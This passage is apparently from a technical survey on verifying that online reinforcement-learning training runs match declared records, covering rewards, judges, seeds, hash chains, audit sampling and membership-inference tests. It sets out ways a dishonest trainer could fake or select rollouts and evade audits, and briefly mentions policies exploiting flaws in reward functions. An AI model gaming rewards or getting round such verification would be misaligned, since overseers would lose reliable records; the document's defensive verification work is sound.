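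Liu and Sharma offer a useful way to locate the gap. Their system records every update during the run, and they count an update as invalid if

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) ≠ f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for the weights, sᵢ for the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, dᵢ for the batch and f for the declared update rule. The batch appears only as an input. In online reinforcement learning it is also the result of a computation, which one could write as

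dᵢ = g(θᵢ, prompts, random choices, rewards, filter)

A run can follow f exactly and still depart from the declared g at every step. Liu and Sharma say their present system covers only the training process, and they tested it on ordinary language-model training, where the question of g does not arise. To rule out undeclared selection, a verifier would need every rollout the policy generated (including discarded ones), the filter, and some assurance that the list of rollouts is complete. Proposals to fix the random choices in advance and to commit to each batch as it appears are attempts to supply parts of this evidence.

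The seriousness of the two failures depends on the rule the verifier wants to enforce. Choi and colleagues list several possible aims, including checking whether a model had more training than its developer reported and whether it learned from a forbidden kind of data. If the rule limits computation, the purpose behind a selection is irrelevant, but discarded rollouts still count towards the limit. Suppose generation takes 75 units of computation and updates take 25, and the trainer discards half of the rollouts before the update without recording them. The record then accounts for only 37.5 + 25 = 62.5 of the 100 units. If the rule bans training towards some capability, the purpose matters, and even a complete record of harmless-looking rollouts might not show whether the trainer complied.

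### Rewards from a fixed program

A trainer free to report any rewards could explain many different updates with the same rollouts. The verifier therefore wants to confirm that each recorded reward is the one the declared scoring procedure gives for that prompt and rollout. Neither 2023 paper analyses this step, so what a verifier can check has to be inferred from how each kind of reward works.

Rewards are easiest to verify when a fixed program computes them. *DataFlex-RL* uses one such program for each subject. They compare the model's boxed answer with the reference answer in mathematics, check whom the model identifies as truth-tellers and liars in logic puzzles, and look for the correct letter in multiple-choice science questions. The trainer can hash the programs and reference answers before the run, and then has to record the full text of each rollout. The verifier can then recompute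 any reward in a fraction of a second without a GPU.

The record must include small details, such as how the program extracts the answer from the text. *DataFlex-RL* warns that the answer formats in training and evaluation can disagree without causing an obvious failure. A verifier with a slightly different answer extractor would compute different rewards for an honest trainer's rollouts. Unit tests with time limits may also pass on a fast machine and fail on a busy one. The trainer can reduce this problem by limiting operations instead of seconds, or by recording the outcome of each test and having the verifier investigate only the disagreements.

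The verifier has to trust that the scoring program measures what its name suggests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run in which a model learned to write Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. The reward gives partial credit to code that builds but fails the proof, so a rising average does not by itself mean that more programs are correct. Late in the run, the model kept improving on the training problems but got worse on held-out problems. A verifier could recompute every reward in such a run, find no errors, and still be wrong to certify that the training had made the model better at writing proven code. To judge that, the verifier has to read the scoring program and test the model.

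Fixed programs only work as rewards where they can recognise a good answer. For its physics experiments, *Composition-RL* started with about 23,000 prompts and ended with about 8,200 on which rule-based checking was reliable. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) deals with mathematical proofs of several sentences or paragraphs, which have no short final answer to compare. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common, so a hard-coded program cannot easily verify both. Essays, research reports and advice are also hard to check this way, so developers who want to train on such tasks need a reward that involves some judgement.

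### Reward models

A reward model can supply this judgement. Developers commonly train it on people's choices of the better of two outputs. If the trainer freezes the reward model before the run, the trainer can hash its weights and commit to them along with everything else. The verifier can then recompute any recorded reward by running the model on the rollout. This takes far more computation than matching a letter but much less than generating the rollout, because the reward model can read the whole text in one pass.

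The hash identifies the reward model the trainer declared, and recomputing the rewards shows whether the recorded values came from it. Neither check shows what the reward model favours or why. An inspector can read the source code of a fixed program, but a reward model is a list of weights, which reveals as little about its origin as the policy's weights do. To find out which data shaped the reward model, the verifier needs a separate training transcript from the trainer.

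That transcript at least covers offline training. The comparisons exist before the reward model's training begins, so the trainer can commit to them and shuffle them with a seed. But the reward model usually starts from an existing language model, so the defence based on random starting weights is unavailable and the verifier needs another transcript for that model's training. The comparisons may also be between outputs of an older policy that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. A full proof for one run can therefore involve several related models. For many rules, the verifier will not need a full proof. It can give the frozen reward model texts it chooses and see which ones score highly, although it might miss a preference that appears only with unusual inputs.

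The position is worse if the trainer updates the reward model during the run. There are good reasons to do this. As the policy changes, it finds outputs that the reward model overrates, and new ratings of those outputs can correct the mistake. The run then has two interacting parts:

1. The policy at step t generates rollouts.
2. The current reward model scores them, and the scores determine the next policy.
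3. People or another model rate some of the same rollouts, and the ratings determine the next reward model.
4. The next policy generates rollouts for the next reward model to score.

Neither model's data exist before the run, since each depends on what the other has done. This combines two of the cases that Choi and colleagues exclude, reinforcement learning and the training of several models together. A commitment at the start covers only the first version of the reward model. The verifier also needs every later version that assigned rewards, the ratings used to train it, and the exact step at which the trainer switched to it. Choosing which rollouts go to the raters creates a second opportunity for undeclared selection. A trainer could report all rollouts and rewards truthfully and still steer the reward model through that choice.

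A compromise would be to retrain the reward model rarely. If the trainer replaces the reward model only every 200 steps, it can publish a hash of each new version before using it, and the model stays fixed until the next replacement. The verifier can then recompute all the rewards within each 200-step stretch, but it still has to establish how each version was produced from the previous stretch's rollouts.

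### AI judges and human raters

A developer can ask a general language model to judge each rollout instead of training a reward model. *VeriGraph* pairs each prompt with one of several kinds of judge prompt, depending on whether the task is question answering or research, and computes the reward as a weighted combination of several components. The reward depends on the judge prompts and the component weights as well as on the judge, so the trainer has to commit to all three. If the trainer runs the judge from stored model weights, the verifier can treat it like a frozen reward model.

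Many capable models that could be used as judges are available only through another company's API, so the trainer never holds their weights and cannot hash them. The trainer can record the request containing the rollout, the model's name and version, the settings and the complete answer. The verifier can then recompute the reward from the recorded answer, but it cannot recompute the answer itself. It could send the same request again, but the company may have changed or withdrawn the model by then, and a judge that samples its output may give a different answer even if the model is unchanged.

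If a judge scores the same rollout slightly differently the second time, the update can change greatly. Suppose a judge gives four rollouts the scores 0.70, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69. The mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation 0.0112, so the advantages are −0.45, 1.34, 0.45 and −1.34. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, score differences of a hundredth or two produce advantages nearly as large as those between right and wrong answers. If the judge repeats the scoring and changes only the second rollout's score, to 0.70, the mean becomes 0.70, the standard deviation 0.0071, and the advantages 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. The second rollout had the strongest positive influence on the recorded update but has no influence on the repeated one. A verifier who allowed each score to differ by 0.02, which seems strict, would have to accept both updates.

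The verifier therefore needs evidence of the judge's original answer. The company that runs the judge could sign each answer or keep its own log, and the verifier could compare the log with the transcript. The verifier would then rely on that company instead of the trainer. This helps if the company and the trainer are independent, but not if a laboratory uses its own model as the judge, or if the verifier is a foreign state that trusts neither.

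When human raters provide the ratings, the verifier cannot reproduce them by rerunning a computation. The trainer can record what each rater saw, the instructions, the rating and the time. The verifier can then check the arithmetic that turned ratings into rewards, or into training data for a reward model. But it has to trust that real people gave the ratings and that nobody told them to apply criteria other than the written ones. It can interview raters or have other people re-rate a sample. Because even honest raters disagree about borderline cases, re-rating can reveal a systematic difference across many ratings but rarely proves that a particular rating is false. Raters may also have a right to privacy, which limits how much the trainer can disclose about them.

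People are too slow to score every rollout in a large run. A batch of 256 problems with eight rollouts each has 2,048 rollouts, so at one minute per rating, a single update would take about 34 hours of work. Human judgement therefore usually enters through a reward model, and the verifier has to check both the model's scores and the human ratings it learned from. The verifier can recompute the scores but must rely on testimony for the ratings.

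### Environments that change

Many rollouts now involve actions as well as text. An agent may run code, query a database or open a web page, then continue based on the result. To repeat such a rollout, the verifier needs the same environment responses as well as the same policy and random choices.

*VeriGraph* is a favourable case for verification. Each prompt comes with a directory of files, and each rollout gets its own copy of the program that executes the agent's commands, so rollouts cannot interfere with one another. If the trainer also records the software versions, a verifier could probably rebuild the environment and rerun the commands. *VeriGraph* trains only on the tokens that the agent wrote, but the transcript still has to include the tool output, because the agent read it before writing its next tokens and a verifier could not compute their probabilities without it.

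The rule that at least one tool call must succeed also makes the training data depend on whether the tools worked. If a database is down for ten minutes, rollouts that would otherwise have counted are left out of the update. The trainer has to record such failures as they happen, since a verifier who repeats the rollout a month later will probably find the database working.

Live websites cannot be rebuilt in this way. A price, a news page or a list of search results may change between two visits, and the agent may itself change a site by filling in a form or posting a message. The trainer can save every response the agent received. With these, the verifier can check that the policy would have written the recorded tokens, and a fixed program or frozen reward model would still give the same score for the saved text. But the verifier has to trust that the responses are genuine. An ordinary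 secure web connection protects the data on the way to the trainer but leaves no signature that the trainer could later use to prove to someone else what the site sent.

This matters for the guarantee because the environment supplies part of the text that shapes the rollout. A trainer who could invent a web page after the fact could make a rollout look like a natural reaction to it. Independent copies of the page, or a third party that handles and logs the agent's web traffic, would make this fabrication harder. A trainer could also commit to a stored copy of the web before the run and have the agents browse that copy. The verifier could then repeat every visit, but the policy would train on a web that never changes, which may defeat the purpose of training on live sites.

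The table applies the premises behind precommitment to three kinds of training. The two columns on reinforcement learning cover more than the published exclusions, which mention only that the data are unknown in advance.

| Premise | Offline training | Online reinforcement learning with a fixed program as reward | Online reinforcement learning with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data exist before the first step | Yes | Only the prompts, reference answers and scoring code | Only the prompts and the first version of the reward model |
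| The trainer settles the data before it can know the weights | Yes, unless it has secretly done the same run before | No, it knows the current weights at every batch | No, and it may also know the current reward model |
| Shuffling the data ties the record to the weights | Yes, with enough data and at least two segments per pass | Not within one update; possibly with a large stock of rollouts | The same, and a reward model retrained on small batches has the same weakness |
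| Training begins from random weights | Yes for a new model, no for fine-tuning | Usually not | Usually not, for either the policy or the reward model |
| The committed list settles what belongs in the training data | Yes, though undeclared additions remain possible | No, the verifier also needs the discarded rollouts and the filter | No, and it also needs the rule for choosing which rollouts to rate |
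| The verifier can recompute the training signal | Yes, from the data and settings | Yes, from the rollout and the program, if time limits do not affect the result | Yes for a frozen model with stored weights; only in part for hosted judges and human raters |
| The environment gives the same responses again | Not needed | Yes for stored files and programs, no for live websites | The same, and a hosted judge may change as well |

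## Proposals to commit to the procedure and to each batch as it is made

A trainer that cannot list its data before a run can still commit to the rules that will produce the data, and to each batch once it exists. Researchers have proposed both kinds of commitment, but mostly for fixed datasets or for checking the outputs of finished models, so applying these proposals to online reinforcement learning takes some inference.

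### A new seed for each dataset

Choi and colleagues extend their seed method to a trainer that receives several datasets and trains on each before seeing the next. Each dataset gets its own seed, and training continues from the current weights. A company that updates its model every month with the latest news could work this way. If it later replaced one article in the March dataset, only the order of the March data would change, but that would be enough to expose the false record.

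Each dataset has to be too large for a forger to find a suitable order by trial and error. The forger can get a new seed by changing the 32-bit number that the trainer picks for the seed formula, or by adding a space to the false document, so the 32-bit limit does not cap the number of tries. Suppose a dataset has 20 documents in two segments of ten. There are 184,756 ways to divide them, so a forger who wants one particular division needs roughly that many tries, which a laptop can make in seconds. With 200 documents in two equal segments, there are about 10^59 ways, which is far too many to try.

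News articles suit the method because they arrive in large blocks, and their publishers wrote them without knowing the model's weights. The verifier can also compare them with the published originals. Rollouts lack these protections, and shuffling adds none to the usual batch, which is used for a single update. Even with a large shuffled stock of rollouts, the seed would only link the declared texts to the updates. It would not show that the policy generated those texts, or that the trainer had not picked them from a larger set.

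### Committing to the rules that make the data

Since rollouts are the result of a computation, the trainer can commit to that computation. The training specification would contain the starting weights, the prompts and their order, the environments, the reward function, the filters, the update rule and the method for drawing random numbers. If every part gives exactly the same bits when repeated, the specification and the random numbers determine the whole run, including data that have not been generated yet.

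*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, notes that online learning is incompatible with a random data order. It suggests that the verifier might instead check that the trainer does not generate its data in a way that helps an attack. One of its methods for tracing synthetic data is to have the trainer hand over the program that produced the data. The survey does not work out how this would apply to reinforcement learning, and it warns that synthetic data can also be malicious, so the verifier may have to audit the program too.

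A malicious specification could pass every repetition. For example, the training code could read precomputed weights hidden in a data file and copy them into the model while appearing to train it. To prevent this, the survey suggests that verifiers prescribe the form of the code:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The loss L measures how badly the model f, with weights Wᵢ, does on the batch Xᵢ. The gradient gᵢ measures how the loss changes with small changes in each weight, and the update rule u may use only gradients. Because u has no access to the data file, it cannot copy weights from that file. The survey proposes limiting u to about 10,000 characters of code, and notes that the form fits common reinforcement learning algorithms. The verifier can then concentrate on the code that computes the loss. In an online run, the verifier would also have to inspect the code that generates,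 scores and filters the rollouts, which these equations do not cover.

Schemes for fixed datasets already commit to detailed specifications. In *OVIG*, the owner's published task determines the batch schedule, the update rule, the randomness and the numerical settings. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) commits to a list of data sources with their licences and quotas. It offers one way of choosing batches that anybody can repeat and another that hides which examples the trainer used. An online trainer could use either to choose its prompts, but would need an additional method for the rollouts.

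Some developers keep similar records for their own use. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes training agents in generated environments, keeps a rollout only if someone could rebuild its starting state and rerun its reward check. Each record includes the environment's seed, the tool versions, every action and observation, and the changes to files. *FSPO* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on a budget, comes with hashes of the configuration and a note of whether the source code had unsaved changes. These records help researchers repeat their work, but a dishonest trainer could write the same kind of record after the run, since no outsider holds hashes from before it started.

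### Making the policy's choices repeatable

A verifier can repeat a rollout even though its tokens are sampled, because a computer samples by comparing probabilities with a random number, and the trainer can commit to how that number is generated. Suppose the policy gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On a line from 0 to 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.8, and the third 0.8 to 1. If the committed random number is 0.62, the next token must be the second. A verifier with the same weights, preceding text and random number gets the same result, so a transcript with the third token in that place is false.

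*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) derives each token's randomness by hashing a seed together with the token's position, so nobody has to store a random number for every token. For reinforcement learning, the hash would also have to include the update, the prompt and the rollout number. Without the rollout number, all eight rollouts for the same prompt would be identical and the policy would learn nothing from them.

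With a known seed, the weights and the prompt determine a single correct text, apart from rounding differences, whereas a verifier without the seed can only reject texts that look implausible for the policy. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to check the outputs of AI services. It measures how far each reported token scores below the one the verifier would have sampled with the same seed, while its simple baseline measures only how unlikely the token is. Neither *DiFR* nor the work on weight exfiltration applies the method to a training run.

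Rounding makes the choice of sampling method important. Different chips can compute slightly different probabilities, so a verifier who cannot reproduce them exactly has to allow small shifts in the boundaries between tokens. If each boundary may shift by up to 0.005 in either direction, a token with a probability of one in a million becomes acceptable for about 1 per cent of random numbers. A trainer could use this to insert words the policy would practically never write. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the outputs of AI services, rejects the rule that uses one random number per token partly for this reason.

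An alternative called Gumbel-max sampling draws separate random noise for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Small rounding errors then change the result only when the two highest totals are nearly equal, and a token with a one-in-a-million probability is still picked about that often. But drawing a random value for every token at each step means that proving the sampling cryptographically takes a lot of computation. As a compromise, *FlashProve-Next* sorts tokens into buckets and draws noise for each bucket.

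Even when the trainer is honest, one different token can change the rest of the rollout, its reward and the next update, and all later rollouts come from the changed weights. A specification therefore determines a whole run only if the computation is bitwise deterministic. Otherwise, the verifier has to start each check from weights that the trainer recorded during the run.

### Random numbers the trainer cannot choose

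A trainer that picks its own seed can generate rollouts with many seeds and keep the ones it likes. How much it gains depends on how many rollouts each seed controls. Suppose it wants the policy to learn a style that appears in one rollout out of 100. If it can pick a separate seed for every rollout, it can fill the whole batch with that style by trying about 100 seeds for each. If one seed controls a batch of 2,048 rollouts, about 20 normally have the style, and even the best of 1,000 seeds would give only about 36. The batch would still be biased, but the trainer would have to generate a thousand times as many rollouts as normal. It could repeat this at every update.

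The seed should therefore come from the verifier or a public source, and only after the trainer has committed to the specification. If the trainer knew the seed first, it could reword a prompt or reorder the list until it got the rollouts it wanted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the hash of the next block on a ledger, which nobody knows at the time of commitment. They use it to choose which training segments to check, but a trainer could also use it to seed rollouts. If the verifier and the trainer distrust each other, each can commit to a secret number. Once both have committed, they reveal the numbers and hash them together to produce the seed.

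Outside numbers also help to date the rollouts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions, for AI workloads in general, that a trainer could make its sampling seed depend on a value from the verifier, which would show that the outputs did not exist before the verifier supplied it. If the verifier sends a number at 10:00 and receives the hash of a batch at 10:20, the trainer had 20 minutes to generate the rollouts honestly or to forge ones that suited it better.

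If the whole run used a single random number, the trainer could use hidden chips to calculate the result in advance. If it disliked the result, it could abandon the run, blame a fault and commit to a slightly different specification to get another number. The verifier therefore has to count abandoned commitments. Using a new number for every update gives the trainer less opportunity to do this. The trainer publishes a hash of the current weights, receives the number, and only then generates rollouts. If a machine crashes halfway through, the trainer has to restart with the old number, because otherwise it could use crashes to get new ones. The decentralised run INTELLECT-2 uses seeds for a narrower purpose, to fix which prompts its workers receive.

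A committed specification and outside randomness together prevent the trainer from inventing rollouts or secretly choosing among genuine ones, provided the verifier can repeat the sampling.

### A chain of updates

To keep the trainer from rewriting the history of the run, the verifier can ask for a commitment at every update. The record would contain the random number, all the rollouts with their rewards, the filter's decisions, and hashes of the weights and the algorithm's running averages before and after the update. The trainer links each record to the one before it:

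hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ∘ recordₜ)

Changing one rollout in record 200 changes h₂₀₀ and every later hash. The zero-knowledge design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also uses a hash chain. A chain kept only on the trainer's disk proves little, since the trainer could rebuild it after the run, so the verifier has to receive each hash as it is produced. A trainer who wants to falsify a record must then do so before sending its hash, without knowing the later weights or which updates the verifier will audit.

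Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, applies such a chain to reinforcement learning on two small control tasks, one of which is balancing a pole on a cart. (This is not the Liu who co-wrote *Training Witnesses*.) The chain covers every step in the environment and every update, with hashes of the weights before and after. A first version also hashed a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two identical runs produced different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the fields that matter for the update. Recording did not change the trained policies, which were identical to the byte with and without the recorder.

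Liu's verifier resets the environment with the recorded seed, repeats the recorded actions and checks that the states and rewards match exactly. This shows that the environment would have responded as reported, but not that the policy chose those actions, because an invented sequence would replay just as well. Liu states that the replay does not recover the weights, gradients or random-number state behind the record, and cannot establish that the recorder was honest. Seeded sampling would allow a verifier to check the actions, and repeating the updates would allow it to check the weights.

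Liu and Sharma's system repeats each update with a set probability. It multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, and hashes those instead of every weight. They prove that any change that leaves these numbers the same must alter many weights, which makes the change easier to detect when the system repeats the update. For a model of about 2 billion weights, recording slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and took at most 1.11 times the memory. These figures come from ordinary language-model training, so they don't include storing rollouts or generating them again. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program, running alongside the training, that the trainer cannot forge or modify, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is a large developer or a state with full control of its machines.

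A trainer can save space by committing less often. *OVIG* keeps evidence only at the ends of each interval, and intervals of 2,000 steps reduced storage by a factor of 1,996 compared with keeping every step. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the same trade-off for network records, where one hash per month would take a month of recomputation to check. In online reinforcement learning with long intervals, the verifier also has to reconstruct the policies in between before it can check their rollouts.

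### How many updates to audit

The arithmetic for sampling segments also applies to single updates. If a share f of the updates is false, k independent random audits all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 per cent of the updates are false, a verifier who audits 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, since 0.95^60 is 0.046. If 1 per cent are false, the verifier needs 299 audits for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, the number is about 3/f, where f is the fraction of updates that are false. In a long run, 299 updates may be a small part of the work. In a run of 1,000 updates, auditing without repeats lowers the number to about 260, but the verifier must still redo about a quarter of the run, including the compute-heavy generation of rollouts.

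Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small image and data classifiers and an autoencoder, none of them trained with reinforcement learning. With ten audits and a tenth of the run invented, at most 35 per cent of the false runs should have passed, and between 31 and 49 per cent did. With three tenths invented, at most 3 per cent should have passed, and between 2 and 4 per cent did. For the model with the worst result, 22 of 45 false runs passed. In 21 of them, the random draws missed the invented part. In the other, the verifier drew a false segment, but the trainer had really computed 35 of its 50 steps, and the resulting error stayed within the tolerance. The false share used in the formula should therefore include only falsehoods that an audit would recognise. If an audit recognises half of them, a false share of 5 per cent works like 2.5 per cent, and the verifier needs 119 audits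 instead of 59.

More audits also produce more false alarms. If hardware noise makes the verifier reject one honest update in 1,000, 299 audits will produce at least one false alarm in about 26 per cent of honest runs. A failed audit should therefore lead to questions and closer checks before any accusation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends much the same for ambiguous findings.

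The trainer must not be able to influence which updates the verifier draws, so the draw must use an outside number, even though computing it from the hash of the finished record alone would be more convenient. A record in which 5 per cent of the updates are false has a 4.6 per cent chance of passing 60 audits. If the draw depended only on the hash, the trainer could make harmless changes to the record and would need to try only about 22 versions on average to find one that passes.

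In the design of Nguyen and colleagues, the scientist commits after each pass through the data, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the others, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, announcing the draws this early is a problem if their total number is fixed, because once all of them have come up, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment, with a fixed probability, whether to check it. In a reinforcement learning run of 1,000 updates, a 6 per cent chance of auditing each update gives about 60 audits without revealing anything about later draws. For a policy with 8 billion weights, the trainer would keep about 2 terabytes of weights from before and after the audited updates instead of 16 terabytes for all of them.

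Random audits are least likely to catch a single large falsification. In a run of 1,000 updates, a trainer could follow its specification for 499 updates and then report an update that leads to the weights of a different, secret run. The hashes would still link up, and auditing 60 of the 1,000 updates at random would have only a 6 per cent chance of selecting the false one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking every segment for such joins with tests that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. If the trainer spreads the jump over 50 updates to make it less conspicuous, 5 per cent of the updates are false, and the 60 audits will probably select at least one of them.

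### Filters, timing and changes of plan

A filter is easier to check if the trainer has committed to it in advance. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the filter in DAPO, a widely used variant of group relative policy optimisation. The filter drops every prompt whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. If it drops 40 per cent of prompts, a trainer needs about 427 to fill a batch of 256. If a public seed has fixed the order of the prompts, the verifier knows which 427 should appear in the record and can tell if one is missing. It can also recompute the rewards to confirm that the filter should have dropped the 171 prompts left out of the batch. Commitments can thus make the list of discarded rollouts complete, as long as the trainer keeps those rollouts.

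Timing is harder to fix in advance. In the partial rollouts of Yao and colleagues, a seed determines the next token only for a given policy, and which policy generates it depends on the speed of the machines. A trainer could delay a machine by a few seconds so that a newer policy takes over earlier, and the delay would look like ordinary congestion in the record. The specification could require the policy to change after a fixed number of tokens, but this would lose some of the time that partial rollouts save. Otherwise the trainer has to commit to each scheduling event as it happens, and the verifier can only look for suspicious patterns.

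Commitments also do little to authenticate web pages, answers from hosted judges or human ratings. Hashing them on arrival stops the trainer from swapping them later, but the trainer could have invented them before hashing.

The trainer also chooses the prompts and the reward function. Outside randomness prevents it from predicting the exact rollouts, but a reward that favours some undeclared behaviour will favour it under almost any seed. The verifier therefore still has to inspect the prompts and the reward function. For public data, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers allowing only datasets that are old enough, since somebody could plant a message in a new one, but this restriction may make models worse.

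Developers often change their plans during a run, for example when the policy learns to exploit a flaw in the reward function. They could commit to each amended specification before using it and request a new random number. But they write each amendment after seeing how the policy has developed, so a developer who amends the reward function every few updates regains much of the freedom that the original commitment took away. An agreement could limit the number of amendments or require a stated reason for each, but this would slow down repairs to a run that has gone wrong.

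## Experiments that look for traces of the declared data in the weights

Repeating updates directly checks that the reported data shaped the weights, but it takes a lot of computation. In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed a faster test that works well for ordinary language-model training. It relies on the fact that language models predict a text unusually well just after training on it. The nearest equivalents for online reinforcement learning look for traces of prompts rather than rollouts, and the traces they find are weaker.

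### Memorisation in ordinary training

A language model's loss on a document measures how improbable the model finds the text. During training the loss falls even on documents the model has never seen, so Choi and colleagues compare each document d with a validation set that the trainer keeps out of training:

M(d, W) = mean loss on the validation set − loss on d

Both losses use the weights W of the same checkpoint. Choi and colleagues call M the memorisation of d. Suppose the document and the validation set both have a loss of 3.30 before training on the segment that contains the document. Afterwards, the validation loss is 3.20 and the document's loss is 3.10. Memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.10, and the general improvement of 0.10 cancels out because it lowers both losses.

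Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset, and measured memorisation at each of the 18 checkpoints. On average, memorisation of the documents in a training segment peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment, then slowly faded. The pattern disappeared when the researchers assigned the documents to segments in a random order. They found the same effect in versions of Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia is a family of public models whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

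A verifier can use the jumps to check the declared data order:

1. It computes the jump at one checkpoint for a sample of documents from the whole dataset, and takes the median.
2. It draws documents from the segment that supposedly came just before that checkpoint.
3. It counts how many of them have a jump above the median.

If the declared order is false, each document has about an even chance of exceeding the median. With 100 documents, the chance of 65 or more doing so is about 0.2 per cent, so a count that high is good evidence that the weights came from training in the declared order, which the seed prescribes. If the verifier pools the counts from all checkpoints, it needs only a few documents from each.

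### What the test catches and what it costs

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false transcript. In one, the trainer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the data behind the final model. When they switched runs after the ninth checkpoint, the weights jumped conspicuously, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting memorization of the segments declared before the switch.

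A trainer could avoid the jump by fabricating the checkpoints in between. Choi and colleagues trained a model honestly up to the fifth checkpoint, then made the rest by mixing that checkpoint's weights with the final weights in varying proportions. They could choose the proportions so that the validation loss followed the honest curve exactly. But the declared segments left no trace in the fabricated checkpoints, and testing 1 per cent of the data was enough to detect this. The trainer could add the trace by briefly training each fabricated checkpoint on its declared segment. Choi and colleagues expect the extra movement of the weights to reveal this, but they did not test it.

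To find omitted data, the verifier looks for documents with unusually small jumps. It picks a threshold that a tenth of the validation documents fall below. In an honest segment, far fewer documents should fall below it, say 1 per cent. If the trainer skipped half the segment, the skipped documents behave like validation documents, and the share rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per cent. Dividing this by 10 per cent gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the fraction skipped. In 20 repetitions with different random seeds, this estimate consistently separated honest segments from altered ones, even when only 5 per cent of the data were missing. A high estimate does not prove that data are missing, so the verifier would retrain the segment to check.

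The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared data, because the verifier cannot measure the loss on documents it does not know about. Choi and colleagues enlarged one segment by 50 per cent with more web text, or by 5 per cent with material from GitHub, and the test detected neither addition. However, the weights moved unusually far in the altered segment, so the verifier could identify which segment to check. Retraining on the declared data alone led to visibly different weights.

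Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks use 1.3 per cent as much computation as training. For every segment, the verifier computes losses on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the segment. Computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, which gives 4 × 0.01 / 3 = 1.3 per cent. This figure excludes the comparisons with more distant checkpoints that reveal missing long-term memory in a joined run. It also excludes retraining, although the full protocol retrains every suspicious segment and some random ones. With 18 segments, each one retrained adds another 5.6 per cent.

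### Why rollouts leave a different trace

The memorisation test cannot be applied directly to rollouts. The policy generated them, so it assigns them high probability before any update. A rollout whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 per token, which training can lower only slightly. Compared with ordinary web text, the rollout would look memorised from the start. The verifier would need a different validation set, made of rollouts that the same policy generated for the same prompts but the trainer did not use.

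An update lowers the loss on rollouts with positive advantages and raises it on rollouts with negative advantages. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the average change in loss can be close to zero even if every rollout influenced the weights. Instead of averaging, a verifier could check whether the loss fell for rollouts with positive advantages and rose for the others. But an update that makes one correct solution more likely probably does the same for similar solutions that the trainer never used, so the test might not distinguish a recorded rollout from a plausible substitute. The trace may also fade if the next checkpoint comes 100 updates later.

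Nobody appears to have published results of this test on recorded rollouts. The closest experiments study membership inference, which uses a model to determine whether its training data included a particular example. In reinforcement learning, the example is usually a prompt.

### Finding training prompts after reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed program scores the model's answers. Their measure of detection is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random training example higher than a random example from outside the training data. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

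*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on the same 64 mathematics problems, with 64 similar problems held out. After two passes of ordinary training on written solutions, the loss on those solutions distinguished the training problems from the held-out ones with an AUC of 0.908. After reinforcement learning, the AUC was 0.494, no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning still had an effect, since accuracy rose from 14.1 to 17.0 per cent on the training problems and fell from 13.2 to 8.8 per cent on the held-out ones. With so few problems, the difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

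The result shows that the loss test cannot simply be reused on reference solutions, whose loss rose by the same amount for both sets of problems. It is weaker evidence about rollouts, because the policy never trained on the reference solutions and the reward depended only on the final answer.

Detectors that use the policy's behaviour do better. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* describes one that compares the trained policy with the model from before reinforcement learning. It samples eight responses to each prompt from each model and measures how much the success rate and token probabilities have changed. A small classifier, trained on prompts whose membership is known, combines these measurements. On Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, the detector reached AUCs between 0.71 and 0.84, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for the loss on reference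 solutions. At a threshold that wrongly flags one in 1,000 prompts from outside the training set, it identified only 7 to 15 per cent of the training prompts, so it could rarely support a claim that a particular prompt was used in training.

The strength of the trace depends on how much the policy learned from the prompt. For prompts that the models solved every time before and after training, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, as expected, since all rollouts from such a prompt have an advantage of zero. A verifier therefore cannot treat a missing trace as a sign of lying. The detector also wrongly flagged easy prompts from outside the training data when the policy had improved on them by learning from other problems.

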